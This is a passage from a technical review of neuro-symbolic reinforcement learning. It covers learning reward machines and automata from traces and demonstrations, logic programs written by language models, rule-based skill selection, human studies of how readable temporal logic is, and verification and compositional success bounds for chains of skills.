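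2. On the next run, the robot goes to a first. The automaton moves to "finished", but the run continues, so the incomplete trace ⟨{a}⟩ is a counterexample. The program changes the condition to c. This fits both traces, because the goal trace now reaches "finished" at its first label and stays there.
3. On the next run, the robot reaches c, and the automaton again moves to "finished" too early. The new counterexample is the incomplete trace ⟨{c}⟩.

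A two-state automaton can't fit all three traces. To accept the goal trace, it would need an arrow from "start" to "finished" that matches {c} or {a}, but neither label by itself may lead from "start" to "finished". The program therefore adds a state, so that c leads from "start" to the new state and a leads from there to "finished". The new state is the "c fetched" node that a designer would have derived from the formula.

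Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this process must end if the correct automaton is among those the program can express. There are finitely many automata to choose from, and each counterexample rules out at least the current one.

### The cost of searching

The researchers tested ISA in a grid-world office, a crafting game and a continuous world of moving coloured balls. The table gives averages for some of the grid-world tasks. The time is the total spent searching for automata in a run, where any single search timed out after two hours.

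| Task | States in the smallest automaton | Traces needed | Search time | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 9 | 0.4 s | none |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 6 | 29 | 19 s | none |
| Visit four places in order | 6 | 55 | 163 s | none |
| Get gold | 6 | 31 | 61 s | none |
| Make a bed | 7 | 37 | 36 min | 5 of 20 |
| Get a gem | 8 | 117 | 103 min | 9 of 20 |

The averages leave out the runs that timed out, so they understate the difficulty of the last two tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also made the search easier by shortening the traces, ruling out automata with cycles and allowing only one arrow from any state to another. A recipe like the hot dog, with 22 nodes, would be far too large for this method.

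The number of traces is small because ISA stores only counterexamples, but the agent practised for 10,000 episodes on the grid-world tasks and 50,000 in the ball world. It also has to complete the whole task once before it has any automaton to guide it, which can take a long time on a task with many steps.

In cases where the search finished, the agents eventually did about as well as agents with a handwritten automaton. Each time the automaton changed, agents with one skill per condition, such as "reach c", kept their skills and only had to relearn how to choose among them, while agents with one policy per automaton state had to start again.

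Another limit is that propositions refer to specific things, so a task such as "visit any blue checkpoint" has to name every blue checkpoint separately. *FORM* (2025) addresses this by learning reward machines in first-order logic, which can describe a whole class of objects at once. It also reports the same scaling problem in the earlier ILASP methods.

### Machines that call other machines

Learning several small automata instead of one large one can keep the search small. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine.

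In their crafting game, an agent makes a book by obtaining paper and leather, in either order, and then going to a workplace. Paper and leather each take two steps. The main machine, called the root, doesn't contain these steps. It has arrows that call a paper machine and a leather machine. A call to the paper machine works as follows:

1. The agent completes the first step for paper. The root records which state to resume in, and the paper machine takes over. It reads the same label and moves to its middle state.
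2. The agent completes the second step, and the paper machine reaches its accepting state.
3. Control returns to the root, which moves to "paper made".

While the paper machine is running, progress on leather doesn't count. If the first steps for paper and leather came true at the same moment, the root could start either call, so one of the arrows also requires the other machine's first step not to be true. No machine may call itself, even indirectly, and a failure in any machine makes the whole task fail.

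A flat machine for the same task has to contain the steps for leather twice, once for an agent that has already made paper and once for an agent that hasn't, and likewise the steps for paper. It therefore needs nine states, while in the hierarchy the root needs five and the other two machines need three each. The hierarchy has more states in total, but the program never has to find more than five at once. Since search time rises so steeply with the number of states, this makes the search much faster.

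The hierarchy can also be much smaller overall than an equivalent flat machine when its machines call the same machine repeatedly. Suppose the lowest machine has two steps, and each machine above it calls the one below twice in a row. Ten machines with three states each then describe a task of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, for which a flat machine needs 1,025 states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the flat version can be exponentially larger under certain conditions.

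The hierarchy also makes it easier to obtain the first goal trace. The agent first learns the simple tasks and the skills for them. An agent that can already make paper and leather is much more likely to finish a book by chance than one that moves at random. In the experiments, the method learned hierarchies for tasks whose flat machines it could not learn efficiently from scratch. Agents with a handwritten hierarchy also learned faster than agents with the equivalent flat machine.

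This method needs a set of tasks that build on one another, each with its own success signal. Someone therefore has to choose useful tasks in advance, such as obtaining paper and leather, and the program discovers only how the tasks fit together.

### Learning from demonstrations

An agent that learns from its own runs needs a success signal and many attempts. Recordings of an expert provide successful runs from the start. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) extract an automaton from recordings of robot arms. The recordings contain camera images, joint positions and movements, but no propositions.

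Their method, ENAP, is based on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* puts two histories into the same automaton state if every continuation gives the same result after both. In the delivery task, "nothing yet" and "a" share a state because fetching a first makes no difference to what remains. The history "c" needs a different state because adding a finishes the task after "c" but not after "nothing yet". To find such differences, L* queries a teacher about the results of particular sequences, then proposes an automaton and requests a counterexample.

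A set of recordings can't answer questions about sequences that nobody performed. It also contains images instead of symbols. ENAP deals with this in four steps:

1. A neural network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar observations. Each group becomes a symbol, so the clusters take the place of a labelling function.
2. A recurrent network summarises everything up to each moment as a vector. The extended L* treats moments with sufficiently similar vectors as the same automaton state. It looks up what followed them in the recordings and adds a state whenever it finds a vector unlike all the others.
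3. The program checks the automaton against test recordings. If no path through the automaton matches a recording's symbols and approximate movements, it adds states from that recording and tries again.
4. For each arrow, the program averages the recorded movements. Another network then learns a correction to this average from the current observation.

At run time, the arm makes the average movement plus the correction. If the average is 2 centimetres to the right and the correction is 0.3 centimetres to the left, the arm moves 1.7 centimetres to the right. Training the correction also changes how the first network represents images, so ENAP repeats the process from the clustering step.

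Pan and colleagues compared ENAP with several policies trained on the same demonstrations. These included a Gaussian mixture policy and π₀, a large pretrained model that maps images and instructions to movements. On physical robots, they compared it with π₀.₅, a later model in the same series:

| Task | ENAP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 76% | 74% (Gaussian mixture), 73% (π₀) |
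| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 63% | 53% (Gaussian mixture), 52% (π₀) |
| Stacking Lego (physical) | 88% | 59% (π₀.₅) |
| Sorting objects (physical) | 94% | 76% (π₀.₅) |
| Hanging up a hanger (physical) | 94% | 65% (π₀.₅) |

ENAP has about 23 million parameters, compared with more than 3 billion for π₀ and π₀.₅. It also performed better with little data, and its success rate at stacking cubes held up when the researchers used only a quarter of the demonstrations. Its lead on that task was small with the full set. The percentages for the physical robots are consistent with 17 trials per task, which would make the Lego result 15 successes against 10.

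The quality of the image representation affected success more than the automaton did. When ENAP used the encoder of a nearly ideal policy, its success rose to 99% for the cubes and 86% for the peg. That policy had reached 98% and 87% without an automaton. The better encoder raised ENAP's success by more than 20 percentage points on each task, at least twice its lead over the competing policies.

ENAP can also extract an automaton from an existing model. On one sequence of five household tasks, the pretrained model FLOWER completed all five stages in 91% of runs, and ENAP raised this to 97%. On a second sequence, where later stages depend on earlier ones (the drawer must be open before a block can go in), ENAP raised the completion rate from 16% to only 28%.

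The extracted automaton also works differently from a handwritten one. In the Lego task, it branches for different starting positions of the brick. However, the correction network in effect chooses the branch, because its movement determines what the camera sees next, and the automaton then follows the transition that matches. The automaton also has a loop at the stage where the arm aligns the brick, so the arm stays in that stage and tries again if the brick isn't yet in position.

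The states start without names, so Pan and colleagues used a GPT model to give them names such as "Hold", based on typical images from each cluster. They got differently shaped automata for the peg task with different encoders, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to settings such as the similarity threshold. They consider the best automaton to be the one that leads to the best control. This is a reasonable standard for part of a policy, but it means that the automaton doesn't define the task.

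### Logic written by language models

A language model can contribute general knowledge that isn't in the traces. It can also start from a natural-language instruction, which states at least part of what somebody wants. In recent work, the models usually write programs instead of automata. These programs contain the branches and loops, and call ready-made actions or neural networks to perceive or act.

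*Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents in household and web-like environments. Earlier methods often turned a successful run into a fixed script, such as "open the fridge, take the apple", which fails if the apple is somewhere else. The paper's method, NSI, produces a program that checks whether the fridge contains the apple and searches elsewhere if it doesn't. A language model translates each observation into logical statements, such as contains(fridge, apple), and an interpreter uses these statements to evaluate the program's conditions.

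NSI checks a new program by replaying recorded expert runs, because it is often impossible to put the environment back into exactly the same state. A program is consistent with a recording from a given moment if every action it produces matches the expert's next action. NSI looks for the program with the highest score:

score = number of recorded moments from which the program is consistent − λ · length of the program

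Here λ sets the penalty for extra length. Suppose the apple is in the fridge in one recording and on the table in another. The fixed script can reproduce only the first recording, while the program with a condition can reproduce both. The program with a condition therefore scores higher if the additional moments it reproduces outweigh the penalty for its additional length.

This check takes little compute and is safe because it doesn't run anything. But a program gets no credit for an action that differs from the expert's, even if it would have worked just as well. The check also can't test a branch that no expert took. If a skill fails during use, NSI records how the agent recovered and adds the recovery to the program as a new branch. Shao and colleagues report that NSI outperformed earlier skill-learning methods across a range of tasks.

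In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) run the programs instead of replaying recordings. Their agents carry out office and scientific tasks on a computer. A language model converts one attempt by an ordinary agent into a program. Calls in the program, such as "click the File menu", use a vision model to find the right place on the screen. The program runs several times, and two language-model judges check the results. One inspects the final state of the computer, and the other examines the screen after every step to find the first mistake. If the program fails, the ordinary agent continues the task from there, and a coding model uses what the agent did to rewrite the program.

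One task was to make the background of every slide in a presentation blue. The first program pressed the keys for "select all" and chose a colour, but only the first slide changed. The judges identified the failure, and the agent switched to editing the presentation file directly. After two rounds of repair, the program succeeded in all three test runs.

The table compares these programs with agents that plan every step from scratch. The last two columns give the share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts.

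| Benchmark and model | Agent, single run | Program, single run | Agent, three of three | Program, three of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 48.7% | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

The programs failed in 27% to 71% of single runs. On OSWorld, they succeeded slightly less often than the agents in a single run, but they behaved more consistently, even in their mistakes. With Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, at most about 3% of the tasks had mixed results, so a program that failed once almost always failed all three times. The method returns its latest version when it runs out of attempts, so some of these programs had never satisfied the judges.

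The repairs made a large difference with one model and a small one with the other. Programs that Suh and colleagues converted without judging or repair succeeded in 46.7% of OSWorld runs with Claude Opus 5 and 51.5% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The finished programs were 15 to 217 times cheaper to run than the agents, and the savings covered the cost of learning after 3 to 27 runs.

### Rules that no run has broken

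An automaton can fit every trace and still omit a rule that matters. If the robot in the delivery task has never touched the obstacle, ISA has no dead-end traces, and its automaton has no "violated" state. If the first collision happens before the robot has fetched c, the new automaton needs an arrow from "start" to "violated", but the traces don't require one from "c fetched". The smallest automaton leaves out that second arrow, so in it a collision on the way from c to a has no consequences. The robot has to hit the obstacle in both states before ISA can learn the complete rule.

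For the task of visiting four places in order, the traces used to learn the final automaton included an average of 15 runs in which the agent broke a decoration. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a physical arm next to a hot grill.

Sometimes the environment prevents the robot from breaking the rule. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe an office where the agent can't reach the delivery point without passing the coffee machine. From runs in this office, ISA learns only "reach the delivery point", since no trace shows that coffee was necessary. In another building, the agent would arrive without coffee. A badly chosen proposition can have a similar effect. If one of the propositions is "the task is complete", the smallest automaton checks only whether that proposition is true and contains no subgoals.

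Even unlimited experience can't reveal a rule that the success signal leaves out. If the robot still gets credit for a delivery after driving across a flower bed, no counterexample will arise. ISA recovers the structure of a success test that somebody has already programmed, including the test's mistakes.

Demonstrations have a different weakness. Experts avoid the obstacle, so their recordings contain no collisions and don't show whether an action the experts never took was forbidden or just unnecessary. An automaton inferred from the recordings may also encode a habit as a rule. If every demonstrator fetched c first because it was closer, the recordings would look the same as if the task required that order.

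Several remedies exist, and each adds information that the original traces lacked. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained their agent in 50 randomly generated offices, so that in some of them it could reach the delivery point without coffee. They also discuss a 2019 method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, which looks for the automaton that best predicts the next observation, rather than the smallest automaton. They argue that this method doesn't overgeneralise in the same way. But such an automaton still describes how the environment behaves, and a person may care about only part of that.

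Another remedy is to ask questions, as in the L* algorithm. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe work by Gaon and Brafman (2020) in which the agent answers the questions itself. It tries to carry out a sequence of actions to find out what happens afterward, and it checks a proposed automaton against earlier runs. They warn that these answers can be wrong in large environments, where the agent is unlikely to have seen the relevant run. The method also yields only more facts about what the environment rewards.

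A person who knows the task's purpose could answer, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of propositions. L* needs an answer for every combination of automaton state and label. The delivery task with cancellations has three unfinished states and four propositions, which allow 16 labels, so L* needs at least 48 answers. With ten propositions, it would need 1,024 for every state.

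A language model might supply an obvious rule without being asked, such as not breaking things on the way. The checks described above do little to encourage this. In NSI, a safety condition that never made a difference in the recordings lowers the score, because it makes the program longer without reproducing any more moments. The judges of Suh and colleagues assess each run against the user's instruction, but they have no separate list of what the user would have forbidden.

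The simplest remedy is for a designer to read the automaton and add the missing arrow. With ISA, the next counterexample would start a new search, which could remove the arrow because the traces still don't require it. To prevent this, the designer could add the dead-end trace ⟨{c}, {o}⟩ to the collection by hand, so no robot would have to hit the obstacle. Similarly, the trace of an agent that reaches the delivery point without coffee and gets no credit would correct the office automaton, even if no agent could produce that trace in that building. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that ILASP already accepts such impossible traces as negative examples. The designer still has to notice that a rule is missing, and can write the trace only if a proposition exists for what the rule forbids.

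## What does the separation make readable, and to whom?

Suppose somebody sees the delivery robot turn west in the middle of the corridor and wants to know why. They could be asking any of three things:

- Why is the robot running this skill now? The automaton is in "c fetched", and the only subgoal that leads on from there is a.
- What did the robot train this skill to achieve? The reward function penalises moves and collisions, and each training run ended at a.
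- Why did the robot make this particular movement? The skill's network gave "west" a higher value than "east".

A person can check an explanation of why the controller chose a skill and what the skill is for by reading the automaton and the reward function. An explanation of the movement itself only restates a network's output, and dividing the controller doesn't change that.

The logic layer fully explains the choice of skill only when it leaves a single candidate. For "a or b, then c", the automaton allows either package, and the planner of Araki and colleagues picks the route with the better score. A reader can compare the scores, but when the skills are trained, the scores are a network's estimates. Other designs are less readable. LTL2Action, for example, passes the whole remaining formula to one policy, so a reader can see what is left to do but not which part the robot is working on.

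### Rules that choose among neural skills

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) designed a controller called NEXUS to make the choice of skill readable, and tested it mainly on video games. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her child.

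NEXUS uses rules instead of an automaton. The rules refer only to the current state of the game, which is enough here because that state already includes the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The Seaquest agent has three skills, each with its own network and reward function:

- "Fight enemies" earns 1 point when the game score rises and loses 1 point when the player loses a life.
- "Rescue divers" earns a reward when the number of divers on board goes up.
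- "Surface" earns 0.1 points when the oxygen refills.

All three networks learn from every step of play, each with its own reward, so the surfacing skill can learn from steps the agent took while fighting. NEXUS also chooses a skill at every time step instead of waiting for the current one to end, so it can stop fighting as soon as the oxygen runs low.

Emunds and colleagues compared three meta-policies. The neural one is a learned value function, which estimates the future game score for each skill and picks the highest. The rule-based one goes through a list and stops at the first line that applies:

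1. If the oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. If an enemy is close, fight.
3. If a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The mixed version uses rules to filter the skills. The rules always allow fighting, but they allow rescuing only when a diver is available and surfacing only when the oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. A learned value function then picks one of the allowed skills.

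If the rule-based submarine heads for the surface with only two divers, the reason must be low oxygen. In the mixed version, the rules explain only why surfacing was possible. Emunds and colleagues show a scene where the agent fights when both an enemy and a diver are nearby. They write that it does so "likely" because the diver is close to the enemy, so even the designers had to guess at the agent's reason.

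The rules often allowed more than one skill at once. The mixed agent spent about 20% of its steps rescuing divers, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed rescuing in about two thirds of all steps, and the agent could also have fought in each of those. When the rules allowed surfacing, the agent surfaced only 70% of the time, so a reader who took the rule to mean "the submarine surfaces when its oxygen is low" would often have been wrong.

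### Counting rules and checks

To estimate how easily a person could work through a decision by hand, Emunds and colleagues counted the rules, the predicates (single conditions such as "the oxygen is low") and the average number of conditions to check per decision. They compared NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier method whose rules choose single actions such as "up" or "fire":

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Predicates | Checks per decision |
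|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rule-based | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last column gives the average number of checks across the possible outcomes, each counted equally. In the rule-based version, surfacing takes one check if the oxygen is low. Fighting a nearby enemy takes three, because both conditions for surfacing must fail first, and the remaining two outcomes take four each. The average is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.

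The figure for NUDGE assumes that the reader checks every condition of every rule that fails. Stopping at the first false condition in each rule would, in the best case, reduce the average to about 10.4, which is still more than three times the figure for NEXUS.

The larger problem is that NUDGE's 46 predicates determine every movement, while the four in NEXUS determine only the skill and neural networks do the rest. Emunds and colleagues state that their counts leave out these networks. The counts also leave out the value function that makes the final choice in the mixed version, so this version has the lowest counts although its decisions are harder to explain. A designer can therefore improve any policy's score on this measure by moving part of the decision into a network.

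A short predicate can also hide a mistake. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for Seaquest from the game's manual. Its draft calculates the number of divers on board as six minus the number of diver positions in the game state. The result would apparently be six, a full load, whenever no diver was in view, and the submarine would surface for no reason. A reader who saw only the condition "all the divers are on board" would not notice the error.

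Emunds and colleagues corrected the drafts by hand. They used the game's own count of divers, set the thresholds for "close" and "low", and moved surfacing ahead of dealing with nearby threats. These edits show that the people who built the system could read its rules well enough to change them. They did not run a user study to test whether anyone else could, and leave that for future work.

### How the readable versions played

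Emunds and colleagues measured both the score and progress towards the goals in the game manuals, because an agent can collect points without pursuing those goals. They also tested the trained agents on simplified games without enemies or other threats. The table gives the number of divers collected in Seaquest and the share of the level completed in Kangaroo, averaged over six training runs with different random seeds. PPO and PQN are standard methods that train a single neural policy, and BlendRL combines rules for single actions with a neural policy.

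| Controller | Divers | Divers, simplified | Level | Level, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, rule-based | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

Figures above 100% presumably include progress after the first level.

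All three versions of NEXUS did better than PPO and PQN on these goals. The neural and rule-based versions use the same skills, so comparing them shows what the rules contributed. In the normal games, the rules improved the averages and reduced the standard deviation from 4.2 to 0.7 divers and, in Kangaroo, from 29 to 3 percentage points.

The rules made the largest difference in the simplified Seaquest, where the rule-based agent collected six times as many divers as the neural one. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to rules that switch off skills the agent no longer needs. But in the simplified Kangaroo, the rule-based agent did slightly worse on average than the neural one, whose results varied widely.

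The separate skills also mattered, because readable rewards alone were not enough. Emunds and colleagues trained a single PQN network on the same skill rewards, combined in three ways, including one in which the rules selected the reward at each moment. All three agents performed far worse than NEXUS because they learned some of the skills but failed to coordinate them.

BlendRL did better than NEXUS on all four measures of progress, and NUDGE did better than NEXUS in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of the older methods' success on simplified games to detailed hand-written rules, such as firing when a visible enemy is in front of the submarine at the same depth. NEXUS takes less manual work and has shorter rules, but these results don't show that it plays better than other rule-based methods.

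The experiments also assumed that object detection works. Every agent received the objects and their positions directly from the game, so the rules did not depend on camera images.

### Can people tell what a specification permits?

Researchers often treat temporal logic as readable because each symbol has an exact meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made claims of this kind and found 25. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu and colleagues also cite the hot-dog study, which has "interpretable" in its title, as an example of the assumption.

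They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win for blue, whether some of those plans would let blue lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

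On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Most of the participants' judgments were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan, instead of considering all the plans the specification allows.

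In the delivery task, a run can satisfy ◇(c ∧ ◇a) and still touch the obstacle, because the formula doesn't mention the obstacle. A reader who pictures a run that avoids it can easily miss this. The mixed rules for Seaquest are easy to misread in a similar way. They contain a line about low oxygen, but they always allow fighting, so they permit a run in which the submarine never surfaces.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the people who had it were just as confident when they were wrong.

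The length of a specification and the depth of its nesting had no significant effect either, although accuracy tended to fall slightly as they increased. All the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so longer ones might still be harder to understand. But the result gives some reason to doubt that people will understand a specification well just because it has few rules.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teaching would help, comparing no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, higher than in the earlier experiment, but the teaching can't explain the improvement because accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three conditions.

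People do better when they judge a single run. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied students of formal methods and researchers who already knew LTL. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants judged whether one run satisfied a formula more accurately than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own study judged all possible runs. The comparison is imperfect because Greenman and colleagues tested trained people and offered two answers instead of three.

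The study's participants made the most mistakes when translating English into LTL, which is what a designer has to do to write a specification. Some, for example, misunderstood "until" and wrote (x U y) ∧ ◇y, as if x U y did not already require y to happen. The redundant ◇y doesn't change the formula's meaning, but a designer with the same misconception could use "until" for a task in which y may never happen. The controller would then count a harmless run as a failure.

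*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result for people without training in logic, who used an interface called ASQ-IT to describe an agent's behaviour on a road. The interface translated their descriptions into formulas in a version of LTL for finite runs. Overall, they were very good at forming and interpreting these queries, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" and some ignored constraints on the course of the run. These results suggest that people can use logic to ask about behaviour they have in mind. Finding behaviour that nobody thought of, as in the capture-the-flag experiment, is harder.

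Splitting up a long specification can also make it easier to read. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, cite a task of collecting five keys and opening five doors whose automaton had 65 nodes and 792 arrows, a graph few people could read. They arrange several short formulas in levels, so that a formula on one level can refer to a whole formula on the level below. In their user study, people understood complex tasks more easily in this form than as a single formula. Reward machines that call other machines may have a similar advantage.

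### Logic that disappears after training

The logic layer can also serve only as a teacher. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, use it to keep agents from settling for easy points. In Kangaroo, for example, an ordinary agent stays in a corner and punches enemies instead of climbing. Several of the NEXUS researchers also worked on this method, called H²RL, which has three stages:

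1. The researchers train separate skills, such as "climb up", and then keep them fixed.
2. During pretraining, a logic program chooses among these skills, based on a list of the objects in the game. A neural policy proposes actions from the screen image alone. A third component, the gate, sets how much weight each of the two receives.
3. The researchers discard the logic program, the skills and the gate. The neural policy continues to train by itself on the ordinary game.

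During pretraining, the probability of an action a is

π(a) = β · π_logic(a) + (1 − β) · π_neural(a)

where β is the weight of the logic side. Suppose β is 0.7, the skill chosen by the logic program gives "up" a probability of 0.9, and the neural policy gives it 0.2. The agent then goes up with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It usually does what the skill proposes, so the neural policy gains experience of climbing that it would rarely get by itself.

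In Kangaroo, none of the three standard agents that Ye and colleagues trained without logic reached even the second floor. The logic program with its fixed skills always reached the second floor, but reached the fourth in only 30% of runs. The full combination with PPO reached the fourth in 50% of runs. Two neural policies pretrained with DQN and C51 instead of PPO reached the fourth floor every time without the logic program, outperforming the program that had taught them.

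After further training, pretrained PPO averaged about 132,000 points in Kangaroo, compared with 14,600 for PPO without pretraining. In Donkey Kong, another climbing game, it averaged about 217,000 compared with 4,500, though this result varied widely. In Seaquest, the pretrained policies scored lower than ordinary ones, which Ye and colleagues think may be due to poorly designed rules or skills.

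During pretraining, a person can see which skill the logic program has chosen, although the neural policy may produce the actual movement. The finished agent has no chosen skill to look up. The old rules show what the designers wanted to teach, but the policy may have stopped following them during the free training if other behaviour earned more points. The floor results in the main text don't show whether this happened, because they don't include the PPO agent after its further training. In return, the finished agent runs as fast as any neural policy and doesn't need a list of objects.

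Somebody has to study such an agent's behaviour to find out what it is trying to do. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, search for an LTL formula that matches a finished policy. Every candidate has the form ◇φ ∧ □ψ, where φ is a goal and ψ is a condition that the agent maintains throughout. Their program trains a new policy for each candidate and compares its action probabilities with those of the policy under study. It then tries similar formulas, moves to one that improves the match, and stops when none does.

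Yuasa and colleagues demonstrated this in three simulated environments: a capture-the-flag game, a car park and a robot navigation task. The form of the candidates limits what the search can find. A candidate can express "fetch c, then a" only if the designer supplies a proposition such as "has c", because φ can't contain an order of events. A rule in NEXUS determines which skill runs, whereas the formula is the best match the search found, and the policy may behave differently in situations the comparison didn't cover.

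## Which constraints can be checked or enforced?

People often misjudge what a specification permits, but software can determine this exactly in many cases. For example, given ◇(c ∧ ◇a), a program can produce the permitted run {o}, {c}, {a}, from which the designer can see that the clause □¬o is missing.

A check like this covers only the task, but the robot's skills also affect whether it will behave as the task requires. A designer can test the skills, filter their actions or build a constraint into their training, and each of these methods needs further assumptions.

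### Checks on the automaton alone

The standard technique is model checking, which explores every possible execution of a finite model. It either confirms that all executions satisfy a specification or produces a counterexample, as Manganaris and colleagues explain in their survey of formal methods. Falsification is a weaker technique that only searches for a counterexample, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the specification holds.

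For the delivery automaton, the simplest check is whether the task can be completed. The program searches for a path from "start" to "finished" and finds {c}, {a}. If no path existed, no behaviour could satisfy the formula, and training would be pointless.

The designer may also want to know whether the automaton can reach a state it shouldn't. Suppose a run should count as finished only if the robot has fetched c. The program ignores every label that contains c and searches again for a successful run. The only useful move from "start" is then a cancellation, which leads to "only c needed", where the search can go no further. Every successful run therefore includes c. The same check for a finds a successful run without it, {c}, {can}, which is correct because the customer has cancelled a.

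Another check looks for conflicting rules. Suppose one person asks the robot not to fetch a before c, and another asks it not to fetch c before a:

(¬a U c) ∧ (¬c U a)

The program reports that both rules can be satisfied, because they hold if c and a come true at the same moment. The packages are at opposite ends of the corridor, so this can't happen, but the program reports a conflict only after the designer adds □¬(a ∧ c). The check is exact, but it uses only the facts about the world that somebody has written down.

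A task can also be possible even though the robot can't guarantee it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as realizable if some controller satisfies it whatever inputs the environment supplies. "Fetch c, then wait for the customer to ring" can succeed, but it isn't realizable because the customer might never ring.

The delivery automaton would pass all of these checks even if the robot couldn't move.

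### Bounds for chains of skills

Small failure rates compound across a chain of skills. If each of five skills succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. For the chain to succeed with probability 0.95, each skill must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.99.

In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this calculation. Before each skill's policy is learned, the designer specifies the states where the skill may start, the states where it should end, and a time limit. The designer also sets a required probability of success for the whole task.

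A program then builds a high-level model, which is a small decision process whose actions are the skills. Its states are groups of environment states in which the same skills may start. Running skill i leads to the next group with probability pᵢ and to a failure state with probability 1 − pᵢ. At first, the values pᵢ are unknown, and the program treats them as requirements to be set. Training proceeds as follows:

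1. The program finds the lowest total of requirements for which some meta-policy would reach the overall target.
2. It picks the skill that is furthest below its requirement and trains only that skill for a while.
3. It estimates the skill's success probability from trial runs and enters the estimate in the model.
4. If the skill has used up its training budget, the program no longer requires more from it than it has achieved.
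5. The program recalculates the requirements, and the process repeats until the predicted success of the whole task reaches the target or no solution remains.

Neary and colleagues tested this in a simulated labyrinth with twelve skills, each for crossing one part of it. The robot had to reach the goal with at least 0.95 probability, and touching lava counted as immediate failure. Each action had a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action.

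The program first chose the shortest route, which needed four skills and led through rooms with lava. One skill had to succeed with probability 0.97 but reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. No chain containing that skill could reach 0.95, however good the others became. The program therefore switched to a route that avoided the lava and used five other skills, each of which had to succeed with probability 0.99. It had not yet trained these skills because the first route didn't need them.

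The robot met the overall target after fewer than two million training steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth took about thirty million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because their method is given the places where each skill begins and ends. They got similar results in a second labyrinth, where the robot had to roll a ball with continuous movements.

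### Why a bound must hold from every starting state

A skill's average success rate isn't enough for these calculations. Suppose "reach c" can end on either side of a shelf, and "reach a" then succeeds with probability 0.99 from the north side and 0.60 from the south. A test that starts equally often on both sides gives an average of 0.795. But if "reach c" nearly always ends on the south side, "reach a" will succeed only about 60% of the time.

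The theorem by Neary and colleagues therefore requires each pᵢ to be a lower bound from every state where the skill may start. For two skills, the argument is short:

P(both succeed) = Σₛ P(first ends in s) · P(second succeeds from s) ≥ P(first succeeds) · minₛ P(second succeeds from s)

Here s ranges over the states in which the first skill can successfully end. The second skill's bound holds in all of them, so the inequality is true no matter how often each one occurs, even if the two skills' successes aren't independent. The second skill must be allowed to start in each of these states, since otherwise it would have no bound there.

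### How many trials a bound needs

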